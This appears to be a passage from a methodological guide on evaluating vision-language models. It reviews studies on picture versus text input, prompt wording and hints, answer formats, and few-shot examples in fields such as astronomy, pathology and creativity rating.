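Text is not always the easier format. *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on doodles from Quick, Draw!, an online Google game in which people have 20 seconds to draw a given thing. The test used about 50 doodles for each of 20 things, such as a cat, a key or a house. The models received the doodles either as pictures or as drawing code that lists the points of each pen stroke. The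 code for a house might begin with a line from (10, 169) to (0, 0) and then to (250, 0). The models had to name the thing without a list of options. All six models came out before 2025, so the results describe older models.

At least one model recognised each of the 20 things from pictures, but the models recognised only 12 of them from coordinates. Average accuracy for a single thing reached 65% with pictures but never exceeded about 25% with coordinates. More detail also helped much more with pictures. On the most detailed doodles, accuracy was about 50% with pictures but stayed near 8% with coordinates.

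The team also simplified each doodle step by step to find the fewest straight segments a model needed to name it in at least 25 of 50 tries. The average was 6.7 segments for pictures and 11.5 for coordinates. When models misnamed a doodle given as coordinates, they mostly chose common words. The correlation between how often they wrongly guessed a word and how common that word is in books was 0.91 for coordinates and 0.43 for pictures.

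Pictures probably did better here because naming a doodle does not require exact positions. A drawing of a cat is still recognizable if one ear is slightly out of place, but an ARC answer is wrong if a single cell is. The text version also helped less, because digits in a grid are already in rows, while a list of strokes leaves the model to work out which lines meet and what they enclose. The puddle outlines would have the same problem if given as text, and rotating one would change all its coordinates.

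Freitas and colleagues also conclude that things needing few segments as pictures need few as coordinates. The evidence is thin. The two rankings agreed perfectly for Pixtral and Llama, but they contained only two things for Pixtral and three for Llama. For GPT-4o, with five things, there was no correlation.

The doodles are public, but the team argues that simplifying them makes them new to the models. The exact files may be new, but a simplified house still looks like thousands of other house doodles. The test therefore uses new pictures of familiar things, and the advantage of pictures might not hold for shapes that have no name.

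### What the digits do for the model

A model can read the grid's width, each cell's boundaries and each cell's colour directly from a row of digits. When the puzzle is a picture, the model has to work all this out before it can look for a rule, so the gap between text and picture scores partly reflects this extra work.

A rough calculation shows how much reading errors could explain. Suppose o3 would solve 77.1% of the ConceptARC items whenever it read the picture correctly, and none otherwise. Its picture score of 5.6% would then mean that it read 5.6 / 77.1, or about 7%, of the items correctly. That sounds very low, but a single misread cell can spoil an answer. If a model reads each cell correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its chance of copying a grid of $n$ cells without a mistake is $p^n$. For a 10-by-10 grid and 99% accuracy per cell, this is

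$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this reading step without any rule to find. The models received a picture of a coloured grid and a key from colours to numbers, and had to write out the numbers. Every picture was 512 by 512 pixels, so grids with more cells had smaller cells. The table shows results for grids with three colours, in percent.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini: whole grid right | GPT-5-mini: cells right | Gemini 3 Flash: whole grid right | Gemini 3 Flash: cells right |
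|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 69.7 | 99.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 87.8 |

GPT-5-mini copied almost all of the 6-by-6 grids but none of the 9-by-9 ones. ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30, so a model like this would fail many picture puzzles even with the right rule. As in BlindTest, the vision encoder retained information that was missing from the answers. For two open models, trained probes recovered every cell of 32-by-32 grids.

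ConceptARC contains similar evidence. The output of a "Count" puzzle is often a short row or column, and o3 with Python solved 53% of these puzzles from pictures, close to the 61% that people solved. In "CleanUp" puzzles, the solver must copy most of the grid and remove stray cells. o3 solved 23% of these from pictures, while people solved 89%. But o3 solved only 47% of them as text, so copying from a picture was not its only problem.

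Some pictures of a grid are harder for models to read than others. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) made two image files of each 15-by-15 pattern, one showing black and white squares and the other showing rows of typed characters, with "#" for a filled cell and "." for an empty one. Claude Opus 4.6 found 83% of the filled cells when they were characters and 26% when they were squares. The corresponding figures were 82% and 42% for ChatGPT 5.2, and 63% and 20% for Gemini 3.

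With squares, the models got about 66% to 73% of all cells right. About 73% of the cells were empty, so a blank answer would have scored as well as the best model. The experiment is small, with 15 patterns and one session per condition on the companies' chat websites, but the differences are large.

Levental also added gridlines to make the cell boundaries visible, but Claude still found only 32% of the filled cells, up from 26%. Printing a 0 or 1 inside each square helped Claude and Gemini much more, though Levental tested this on only three patterns. The main difficulty may therefore be keeping track of positions, which readable characters make easier, rather than seeing where one square ends and the next begins.

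An evaluator can restore the missing information one piece at a time. The ARC test in *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) shows each grid as a picture but states its height and width in the prompt, supplies a key to the colours and draws a border around every cell. If a model does better when the prompt states the size, part of its difficulty was working out the size from the picture. Any remaining gap between its scores on this version and on the grid written as digits must have another cause.

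The evaluator can also ask the model to copy each grid before solving the puzzle, then compare picture and text scores on only the puzzles whose grids it copied perfectly. Using the text score on all puzzles would be misleading, because the grids a model can copy tend to be small and may belong to easier puzzles. A gap that remains on these puzzles would be better evidence that pictures affect the model's reasoning as well as its reading of the grid.

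A vision network can solve many ARC puzzles if it does not have to do this reading. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained small networks only on ARC data and combined them to reach 60.4% on the original ARC with two guesses per puzzle, about the average human score. The networks received the grids in two dimensions, like pictures, but with each colour as an exact code, and were trained further on the examples of each new puzzle. Their success shows that a picture-like layout helps with these puzzles, but not that a general model can solve them zero-shot.

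### Results from 2026

By 2026, pictures could work better than digits. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the ARC series, consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scoring compares how many actions a model needs with how many first-time human players needed, and unfinished levels earn no points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 13.33 out of 100 when given digits through the organisers' standard software. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, replaced the digits with pictures in the same software and got 47.32. Pictures therefore scored higher than digits, the opposite of the ConceptARC results, but the task is also different. A player only has to choose the next action, so misreading a cell in a far corner often does no harm.

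The picture version may also have scored higher partly because more of the game fitted into the model's context. A screen takes about 4,000 tokens as digits and 308 as a picture, and a game can last hundreds of turns. Han and colleagues' own software lets a model keep notes and look up old screens. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00 from pictures and about the same from digits, though it used 30.7 million tokens per game with pictures and 71.9 million with digits. This supports the idea that limited memory caused part of the earlier gap, but scores so close to the maximum could also hide a difference in how well the model reads the two formats.

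The 99.00 score does not measure picture reading alone either, because the software could enlarge parts of the screen and report exact pixel colours. Without the colour tool, the score was 94.10. When the team redrew the same games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12, so the model still did worse on harder pictures. The 25 games were public before the model came out, and Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it trained on them.

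*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment with a similar result. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. When the level was given as digits, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. It reached the goal in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial on one level, so it is more an example than a reliable measurement.

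On ARC-AGI-2, where the solver again has to produce whole grids, one of the strongest systems of early 2026 used both formats. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, collected up to 29 answers per puzzle from models working in text, with pictures or by writing code, and had other model runs choose the best two. The system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model. Land argues that different formats lead to different mistakes, so mixing them makes it more likely that at least one attempt is right. The system also made many more attempts than the single model and had a separate step for choosing among them, so the 18.7-point gain can't be credited to the pictures alone. Measuring their contribution would take a run with the same number of attempts and the same judges, but no pictures.

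## Wording the question

Once the puddle sheet is drawn, the evaluator has to write a prompt for it. "Which panel contains the same shape as the one on the left?" is enough, but the evaluator can vary it in four ways. They can reword the request, for example as "Which outline matches the reference?" They can add a hint about what to look at, such as the number of dents. They can split the task into steps, so that the model describes every outline before comparing them. They can also change the form of the answer, so that the model describes where the match is instead of picking a letter. Many experiments change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

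### The same request in other words

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with 61 types of prompt in 15 categories, including bad grammar, prompt length, step-by-step reasoning, role play, rewards and penalties. It used three multiple-choice tests: MMStar (1,500 questions on single pictures), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions from 30 subjects) and MVBench (4,000 questions on videos). The models, eight open ones plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all came out before 2025, so their scores are out of date.

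Changing the prompt moved accuracy by up to 15% for some models. The simplest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly", was close to the best for the open models. Long instructions, formats such as JSON and poor grammar lowered their accuracy. Typos and odd formatting had little effect on the two proprietary models, but instructions affected them more. They did better with room to reason and worse when they had to reply with only a letter. By the team's measure of spread, they were sensitive to all 15 prompt categories, while most of the open models were sensitive to only six.

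"Sensitive" here can mean either that a model follows instructions in the prompt or that irrelevant wording affects its answers. One prompt told the model to act as a careless student, and it cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half. A model that follows instructions should do badly on that prompt. Typos are a better test of the effect of irrelevant wording, and the proprietary models were steadier on that test. The contrast rests on only two proprietary models.

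Giving every model the same plain prompt doesn't make a comparison neutral either. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 5.8 points below the open model InternVL2.5-38B with the simplest prompt (53.5% against 59.3%). When each model's scores were averaged over all the prompts, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth, the two were nearly level, at 57.8% and 57.9%.

A stricter test of phrasing keeps the fact fixed and varies only how the prompt asks for it. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, using a set of computer-drawn scenes called TableTest. Each of its 4,032 two-object pictures shows a pair such as a blender and a cupcake side by side on a table. The team phrased the left-right question in eight ways, and also tried replacing the picture with two sentences saying which side of the table each object was on. The next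 table gives results for six of the eight phrasings on two small open models from 2024.

| Form of the question (accuracy in %) | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the blender left or right of the cupcake? | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Is this statement true or false? | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Pick a correct statement from four | 86 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
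| Pick a statement that does not hold | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
| Fill in the relation between two named objects | 74 | 93 | 84 | 100 |
| Fill in both objects | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |

An evaluator would have concluded from the first question alone that Llama 3.2 could tell left from right almost perfectly, and from the last alone that it could not. Every model recognised at least 96% of the objects when they appeared alone, so naming them was not the difficulty.

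Two of the four statements were always false, so guessing would score 50% when the question asked which one does not hold, and both models scored below that. They handled the same negative wording much better when text replaced the picture, so the wording became a problem when they also had to get the facts from the picture. Across all three models in the study, accuracy on true-or-false questions was 88% for true statements and 66% for false ones. A test that mostly asks about true statements would therefore overstate such models' accuracy.

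### Telling the model what to look at

VisRes Bench compares prompts with and without a hint, using grids of photographs with one missing. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues wrote a generic prompt that asks the model to examine how the pictures change within each row. The guided prompt has the same introduction and answer choices, but tells the model to observe how colours change, how the number of objects changes, or which way things face. The scores below are for two models from 2025, and guessing gives 25%.

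| Rule within each row (accuracy in %) | GPT-5, generic | GPT-5, guided | Gemini 2.5, generic | Gemini 2.5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 93.6 | 96.0 | 89.6 | 97.0 |
| Three different colours | 72.1 | 88.0 | 38.8 | 69.0 |
| Two colours alike, one different | 26.3 | 51.0 | 27.8 | 67.0 |
| Rising or falling number of objects | 47.8 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| One orientation | 21.6 | 22.2 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
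| Average of all 12 single-attribute rules | 43.3 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 62.3 |

Naming an attribute in the prompt helped most when the model could detect it but had trouble identifying it as relevant. Both models found a row of one colour without this hint. When two colours were alike and one differed, they scored near chance until the prompt mentioned colour. Mentioning orientation did not help, which is consistent with the models being poor at judging which way an object faces.

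Malagurski Törtei and colleagues write that models often gain 10 to 40 points on these puzzles from guided prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 each gained that much on three of the twelve rules. On the missing-patch and covered-scene tasks, guided prompts added only about one point on average. On puzzles with several attributes to track at once, GPT-5 gained about four points and Gemini lost nearly two. The headline scores of VisRes Bench all come from guided prompts, so they are somewhat higher than a user who simply uploads a puzzle should expect.

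### Nine strategies for one road scene

Differences get much larger when an evaluator redesigns the whole prompt. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise the conditions under which an automated car may drive. They collected 2,320 road pictures, ten for each of 232 features such as a lane marking, a sign or a kind of weather. They asked GPT-4o to name the features in each picture from a fixed vocabulary, and measured recall, the share of pictures for which the model named the labelled feature.

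| Strategy | What it does | Prompt tokens | Times the picture is sent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type first | Asks for the type of street, then allows only features that suit it | 372 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Re-evaluation | Has the model check its first answers against the picture | 2,793 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Flat list (the baseline) | Offers all 232 names in one list | 1,371 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Experts with retrieval | Has the model describe the picture, then uses the description to look up the eight most relevant features | 1,512 | 5 | 0.53 |
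| Experts | Divides the names among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, with a separate call for each | 2,117 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Stages in one prompt | Goes through signs, markings, scenery, weather and other hazards in a single call, with reasoning | 23,600 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Experts with clearer names | Replaces vague names, for example "number" with "painted_speed_or_route_number" | 12,258 | 5 | 0.65 |
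| Experts in sequence | Makes the stages separate calls, each using what the earlier ones found | 25,980 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Experts with reasoning | Gives each expert written criteria and a short reasoning procedure | 24,460 | 5 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so 0.73 doesn't show what current models can do. The spread is still striking because the model and the pictures stayed the same. If a picture takes 765 tokens, as a four-tile picture did for GPT-4o, the best strategy, experts with reasoning, uses about 28,300 input tokens per picture. That is some 13 times as many as the flat list, which uses about 2,100. The plain experts use about 5,900 and achieved more than half of the gain.

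It is less clear why the expert prompts helped. Calling the model a weather expert may have helped, but that prompt also gave it only 12 names to choose from instead of 232. Making five calls also gave the model five chances to name the right feature, and recall doesn't penalize wrong extra names. A fair test would use the same five calls and short lists without the roles.

Measuring recall also puts re-evaluation at a disadvantage. If the model reviews its list and removes features it can't confirm, recall can only stay the same or fall, even when the list becomes more accurate. Ünal and colleagues attribute the weak results of re-evaluation, retrieval and asking for the road type first to a shared design, in which an early mistake limits the later answers. This explanation is convincing for asking for the road type first, because a model that mistakes a motorway for a country road never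 gets to choose the motorway features. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the method that used experts in sequence also depended on earlier answers and ranked second.

The best strategy included written criteria that defined, for example, light, moderate and heavy precipitation, and described how to distinguish sleet from hail by size and shape. Without such definitions, a model can correctly recognize what is in the picture and still choose a different word from the one in the answer key.

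### Chains of small questions

A second reason to split a task is that the model can't easily give the answer in text. Standard computer vision tasks, for example, require a box around every object or a depth for every pixel. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) splits such tasks into a series of questions about what part of the image shows, because most models answer those questions fairly well. The main models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

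To find a sheep, for instance, a program cuts the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and asks the model whether each cell contains part of the sheep. It discards the cells without any sheep and repeats this on the remaining area until the box fits tightly around the animal. To label every pixel, a program first groups neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture, and the model names each group from crops at several scales. For depth, the model judges which of two regions is farther away, and a program uses many such judgments to rank the regions.

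The chain itself can lower the score, since a box assembled from grid cells is never very exact. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore put specialist vision models, trained for these tasks, through the same chains:

| Task (score out of 100) | Specialist | Specialist with chain | GPT-4o with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, loose fit | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 |
| Object detection, averaged over looser and stricter fits | 80.2 | 51.5 | 31.9 |
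| Naming every pixel | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Finding all pixels of one object | 80.1 | 72.3 | 59.1 |

GPT-4o seems to be 48 points behind the specialist on the stricter detection score. More than half of that gap comes from the chain, and about 20 points remain when both work under the same limits. GPT-4o was still behind on every task. The gap was wider for depth, where GPT-4o ranked 71% of the pairs correctly and the specialist about 94%. With a blank picture, GPT-4o ranked 54% correctly.

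For GPT-4o, the chain was far better than a direct request for coordinates. Other models did not all benefit:

| Object detection, loose fit | Direct request | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.1 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.1 | 39.8 |

Of the five models, GPT-4o scored lowest with direct requests and highest with the chain. Ramachandran and colleagues write that their chains consistently improve on direct prompting, but in their own results Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL scored lower with the chains. GPT-4o had trouble expressing the sheep's position as coordinates, which Gemini 1.5 Pro did rather well, so GPT-4o's low direct score did not mean that it couldn't tell where the sheep was.

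A chain also changes what the score means. The program selects where to look next and does all the geometry, while the model only recognises sheep. This is a good way to measure how much visual information a model can use, but it doesn't show what will happen if a user asks for the box in one sentence.

The number of questions in one prompt can also affect accuracy. Ramachandran and colleagues had the models classify photographs in batches to save money. As the batches grew, the accuracy of o4-mini dropped sharply, while o1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, did better. Putting twenty puddle sheets in one prompt is therefore a different test from sending them one at a time.

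### Whether better models depend less on wording

Ramachandran and colleagues tried several prompts for every task and found that the better models' results varied less between prompts, with GPT-4o's varying least. *Promptception* seems to report the reverse, with GPT-4o among the most sensitive models. However, Ramachandran's prompts were all meant to get a good answer, whereas *Promptception* also used misleading hints and bad role models, which a model that follows instructions closely will act on. Proprietary models also did not always do better in the *Promptception* tests. With the simplest prompt, the open model InternVL2.5-38B beat GPT-4o on MMStar by 15 points.

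The EPFL finding has exceptions. In one task, the models ranked surfaces in a picture by how far they face upwards, and the team correlated these rankings with the true ones. With five different prompts, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.63, −0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.45. The negative values mean that its rankings with the first two prompts tended to reverse the true order. The improvement came with prompts that asked the model to reason first. It is therefore worth trying a second wording on a new task, even with a model that does well on most others.

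### Choosing from a list or answering freely

Most tests of these models are multiple-choice because a program can mark a letter without judgment. The alternative is an open question, such as "What is the main object in the image?" *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of question with the usual fixed list of categories. Studies that compared vision-language models with ordinary image classifiers had reached conflicting conclusions, which *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the answer format.

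Researchers have found a different fault in each common format. In multiple choice, weak wrong options inflate the score. A model that can't tell dog breeds apart can still pick "spaniel" if the other options are "truck", "violin" and "teapot". When the prompt gives the whole list of categories, models sometimes answer with a word that isn't on it, and evaluators discard the answer. With open questions, models did worse only because of how evaluators matched their words to the categories. A model that answers "sofa" can lose the point if the correct category is "studio couch" and the matching is crude. The first fault makes a model look better than it is and the other two make it look worse, so two careful teams can get different results for the same model if they use different formats.

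Open questions also remove the benefit of guessing. *SpatiaLab* (2026) has 1,400 questions on spatial relations in realistic scenes, and every model did worse, by around 10 to 25%, when it had to answer in its own words instead of choosing from options. On the open questions, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9% and people scored 64.9%. Part of such a drop comes from losing correct guesses. A model that knows 41% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 56% with four options, so it would lose 15 points in an open format without being any worse at the task. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing before comparing the formats removes this part of the drop.

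An unfamiliar outline has no name that a model could give in an open answer, so lettered options are the practical choice for the puddle sheet. The evaluator can make the question harder by adding a "none of these" option and including sheets where it is correct, so that a model can't succeed by always picking the closest match.

### Clarifying the task or doing part of it

Some of these changes make a test fairer, and others make it easier. "A rotated copy counts as the same shape" belongs in the puddle prompt, because nobody can work out from the picture what the evaluator means by "same". "Count the dents in each outline before you compare" gives the model a method, and "The match has five dents" gives it most of the answer. Evaluators can check a sentence by asking whether a person with good eyesight would need it to know what counts as correct. If they would need it only to find the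 answer, it makes the test easier.

Whether a sentence in the prompt explains the task or gives away part of the solution depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Telling a model to watch the colours in a grid gives away part of the solution if the claim is that the model can discover the rule, but it explains the task if the claim is only that the model can apply a colour rule. Morra raised a similar issue in a published peer review of a study that compared vision-language models with an ordinary vision network on Gestalt principles, the rules by which people see separate marks as a group. Morra objected that the prompt named the principles to the vision-language models, while the network had learned without being given them.

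The amount that such help raises accuracy can show what made the questions difficult. On questions about complicated tables, *TableVision* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 59.3% to 80.0% when the model no longer had to search for the relevant place, which is good evidence that the search was a large part of the difficulty. It would be wrong to report 80.0% as the model's ability to read tables, because users usually don't know where the answer is. Running both versions, as VisRes Bench does, gives the evaluator a score without help and a measure of what the help adds.

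### Picking the prompt on other items

When an evaluator tries many wordings, the best score is partly luck, as it is with marker styles. Unlike a blue dot, a prompt can also give away answers. An evaluator who reads through a model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt after each round can do this without meaning to, for instance by adding "look closely at the notch on the lower left" because the answers on three sheets depended on that notch.

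Testing on new items exposes this, since the advice about the notch doesn't help with other outlines. Ramachandran and colleagues chose a prompt for each model and task on a small separate set of items, then measured the final score on the test set. Ünal and colleagues chose the best strategy using GPT-4o and then compared four models on the same 2,320 pictures. With so many pictures, luck is unlikely to explain a five-point lead over the second-best strategy. The comparison between models is less reliable, because the other three got a prompt built for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.72. That difference doesn't show which is better, because GPT-4o had scored 0.73 with the same strategy in the first experiment.

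For the puddle sheet, about thirty spare sheets are enough to find ambiguous wording or answers in the wrong format, but too few to choose between prompts whose scores differ by a few points. The evaluator should then finalize the wording before opening the real items and publish the full prompt with the score. Testing prompts on separate sheets does not remove the advantage of a hint such as "Count the dents first", which will help on new sheets as much as on old ones. A score obtained with that hint should be reported with the score from a prompt that only explains the task.

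## Specialist and subjective judgments, with and without examples

Some judgments are hard to describe in a prompt. A pathologist who can tell two kinds of polyp apart may not be able to write down exactly how, and people who rate drawings for creativity usually have no written rule. An evaluator can still show the model a few cases that the pathologist or raters have already judged. In published tests of this approach, models' performance has ranged from nearly matching specialist software to no better than guessing.

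### Sorting telescope alerts

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky repeatedly. Software subtracts an older image from the new one and raises an alert wherever the two differ. Some alerts are real events, such as exploding stars, but many are artefacts of the camera or the subtraction.

Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, sort alerts from three telescopes into real and bogus. The prompt included written criteria (for example, a real source is round and about 5 to 10 pixels wide) and 15 solved examples per telescope, each with an expert's explanation. Gemini's accuracy was 91.9%, 93.4% and 94.1% on the three telescopes. Networks trained for this task commonly exceed 98%, but they learn from far larger labelled datasets.

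For the MeerLICHT telescope, using fewer examples lowered accuracy from 93.4% by about 0.5 points with 12 examples, 1.4 points with 6 and 6.9 points with 3. Most of the improvement beyond the first three examples therefore came from the next three. Stoppa and colleagues don't report a score for the written criteria alone, so it isn't clear how much the first three examples helped.

The choice of examples made little difference. About six months later, the team tried five new sets of 15 examples, and the standard deviation in accuracy between sets was only 0.23 percentage points. Google had since updated the model without changing its name, and average accuracy was now 96.2%. Anyone repeating such a test should therefore record the date as well as the model's name.

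The team also raised the original accuracy to about 96.7% by adding some difficult cases to the examples. Gemini's low ratings of the coherence of its own explanations helped the team identify these cases. But the cases came from the same dataset used to calculate the final score, so the gain may be smaller on new alerts.

The reliability of a detection also depends on how common real events are. The published figures for ATLAS, another of the telescopes, imply that Gemini accepted about 10% of the artefacts. About half of the test alerts were real, so correct detections still far outnumbered false ones. If only 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, the same error rates would give about 95 correct detections and 1,000 false ones.

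*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on alerts from another survey. Unlike in the earlier work, the models also received measurements such as brightness and had to choose among five classes: artefact, asteroid, supernova, variable star and active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of some galaxies). Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning switched on did best, with 60.6% correct, where guessing gives 20%. It separated artefacts from real objects in 86.6% of cases. This score is not directly comparable with the similar earlier results, because four fifths of these alerts were real objects and always answering "real" would have scored 80%. Four of the 13 model configurations scored below 80%.

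On a small subset of the five-class questions, human experts got only 30.7% right. The first alert may contain too little information for people to choose a class with confidence. Claude's higher score shows that a model can outscore a specialist panel when the answer key comes from a source other than the panel. However, the alerts and their labels were already public, so some models may have trained on them.

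### Pathology slides and similar examples

Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used vision-language model, on microscope images of tissue. These results are now dated, but the experiment compared choosing examples at random with choosing the labelled images most similar to the test image, as measured by Phikon, a vision network trained on cancer slides.

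| Examples per class (accuracy in %) | Colon tumour or normal, random | Two kinds of polyp, random | Two kinds of polyp, similar | Lymph node tumour or normal, random | Lymph node tumour or normal, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 |

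Each score is based on about 60 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but scores rise sharply between zero and ten examples in every column.

Without examples, GPT-4V recognised every tumour in the lymph node images but also classified 80% of the normal images as tumours. With ten similar examples per class, it recognised 80% of the normal images as normal and still found nearly all the tumours. The examples may have shown the model how abnormal the tissue must look before a pathologist calls it a tumour.

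Choosing similar examples makes the result harder to interpret. The method used Phikon to pick examples from the whole labelled dataset, so it needed far more than ten labels per class. Some of the specialist skill also came from Phikon rather than GPT-4V. On the polyps, classifying each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in Phikon's feature space was about 10 points more accurate than GPT-4V with ten similar examples per class. Random examples better test what GPT-4V itself can learn from a few cases.

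Ferber and colleagues also retrained four ordinary image networks on the similar examples that GPT-4V saw. GPT-4V beat the best of them by 3.3 points on the polyps and 6.6 on the lymph nodes, or about two and four images respectively. This shows that prompting can match retraining when there are very few examples, but not that prompting is better.

Other researchers found an even larger gain on slides of neurodegenerative disease. According to *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, GPT-4V's score rose from about 40% to about 90% with 20 examples, matching a network trained on 100. The same paper warns that such tests used images with uniform staining, size and resolution. Examples from one laboratory may help less with slides from another.

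### Why a simple classifier gained more

*Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against relying on examples in the prompt. It uses NeWT, a set of 164 yes-or-no tasks on nature photographs, such as telling similar species apart or judging whether an organism is healthy. Both answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

The team gave four vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025 up to 100 labelled photographs in the prompt. For comparison, it trained a small classifier on the vectors that frozen vision encoders produced from the same kinds of photographs. The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash and one of the strongest encoders for each group of tasks.

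| Accuracy in %, by number of labelled examples | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species, Gemini | 49 | 52 | 57 | 53 | 50 | 48 |
| Species, classifier on DINOv2 | – | – | 62 | 70 | 81 | 86 |
| Health, Gemini | 67 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 59 | 46 |
| Health, classifier on SigLIP | – | – | 73 | 87 | 89 | 90 |
| Behaviour, Gemini | 47 | 63 | 60 | 60 | 52 | 46 |
| Behaviour, classifier on SigLIP | – | – | 52 | 76 | 85 | 88 |

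Stevens and colleagues say the vision-language models level off after 10 to 30 examples, but in this table Gemini got worse, and its accuracy with 100 examples was at or slightly below chance. The classifiers kept improving. Even a small version of CLIP, one of the weaker encoders on species, reached 76% with 100 examples.

The classifier was a support vector machine, which uses labelled examples very directly. Let $x$ be the vector of a new photograph, $x_i$ the vector of labelled photograph $i$, and $y_i$ its label, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier computes

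$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. The function $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$ so that the boundary between the two classes leaves the widest possible margin. More examples therefore give a better boundary, as long as the vectors contain the relevant difference.

A vision-language model instead has to use a single prompt to work out which of many differences between the labeled photographs matters and then apply it to the new photograph. Stevens and colleagues suggest that prompting has trouble conveying subtle patterns beyond a certain number of examples. This fits the BlindTest results, where trained probes also did better than the models. Lower resolution is unlikely to explain the gap, because the vision-language models received the original photographs while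 most of the encoders received much smaller versions.

Part of the failure may come from a model always giving the same answer or repeating the label of its only example. Either habit would produce a score of about 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 65% on the health tasks without examples but 47% with one. With one or more examples, it stayed between 47% and 53% in all eight groups of tasks. It is impossible to tell from these scores alone whether the model was answering in one of these ways or was unable to learn the distinction.

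A classifier needs at least one labelled example of each class, and it can only do the task it was trained on. When a judgment has no labelled examples, an evaluator has to use the vision-language model instead. With 30 or more labelled examples, the evaluator should at least train a simple classifier for comparison.

### Judgments without a correct answer

The best available standard for how creative a drawing is comes from the opinions of a group of people, because later observations can't confirm creativity as they can many sky events. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) compared creativity ratings from six current models with human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 992 AI-generated images, each rated by three people, and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches from a dataset in which about 50 people rated each drawing. The models worked zero-shot, with short instructions similar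 to those given to the human raters.

| Correlation with human ratings | AI-generated images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .68 | .68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .66 | .55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .64 | .60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | .64 | .57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .61 | .29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | .57 | .49 |
| Amount of visible edges | .17 | .64 |

A correlation of 1 means that the model's ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with people's, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Values in between can be converted into how often the model agrees with the human average about which of two random images is more creative. If both sets of ratings roughly follow bell curves, the two agree on about 74% of pairs at a correlation of .68 and about 59% at .29, compared with 50% by chance.

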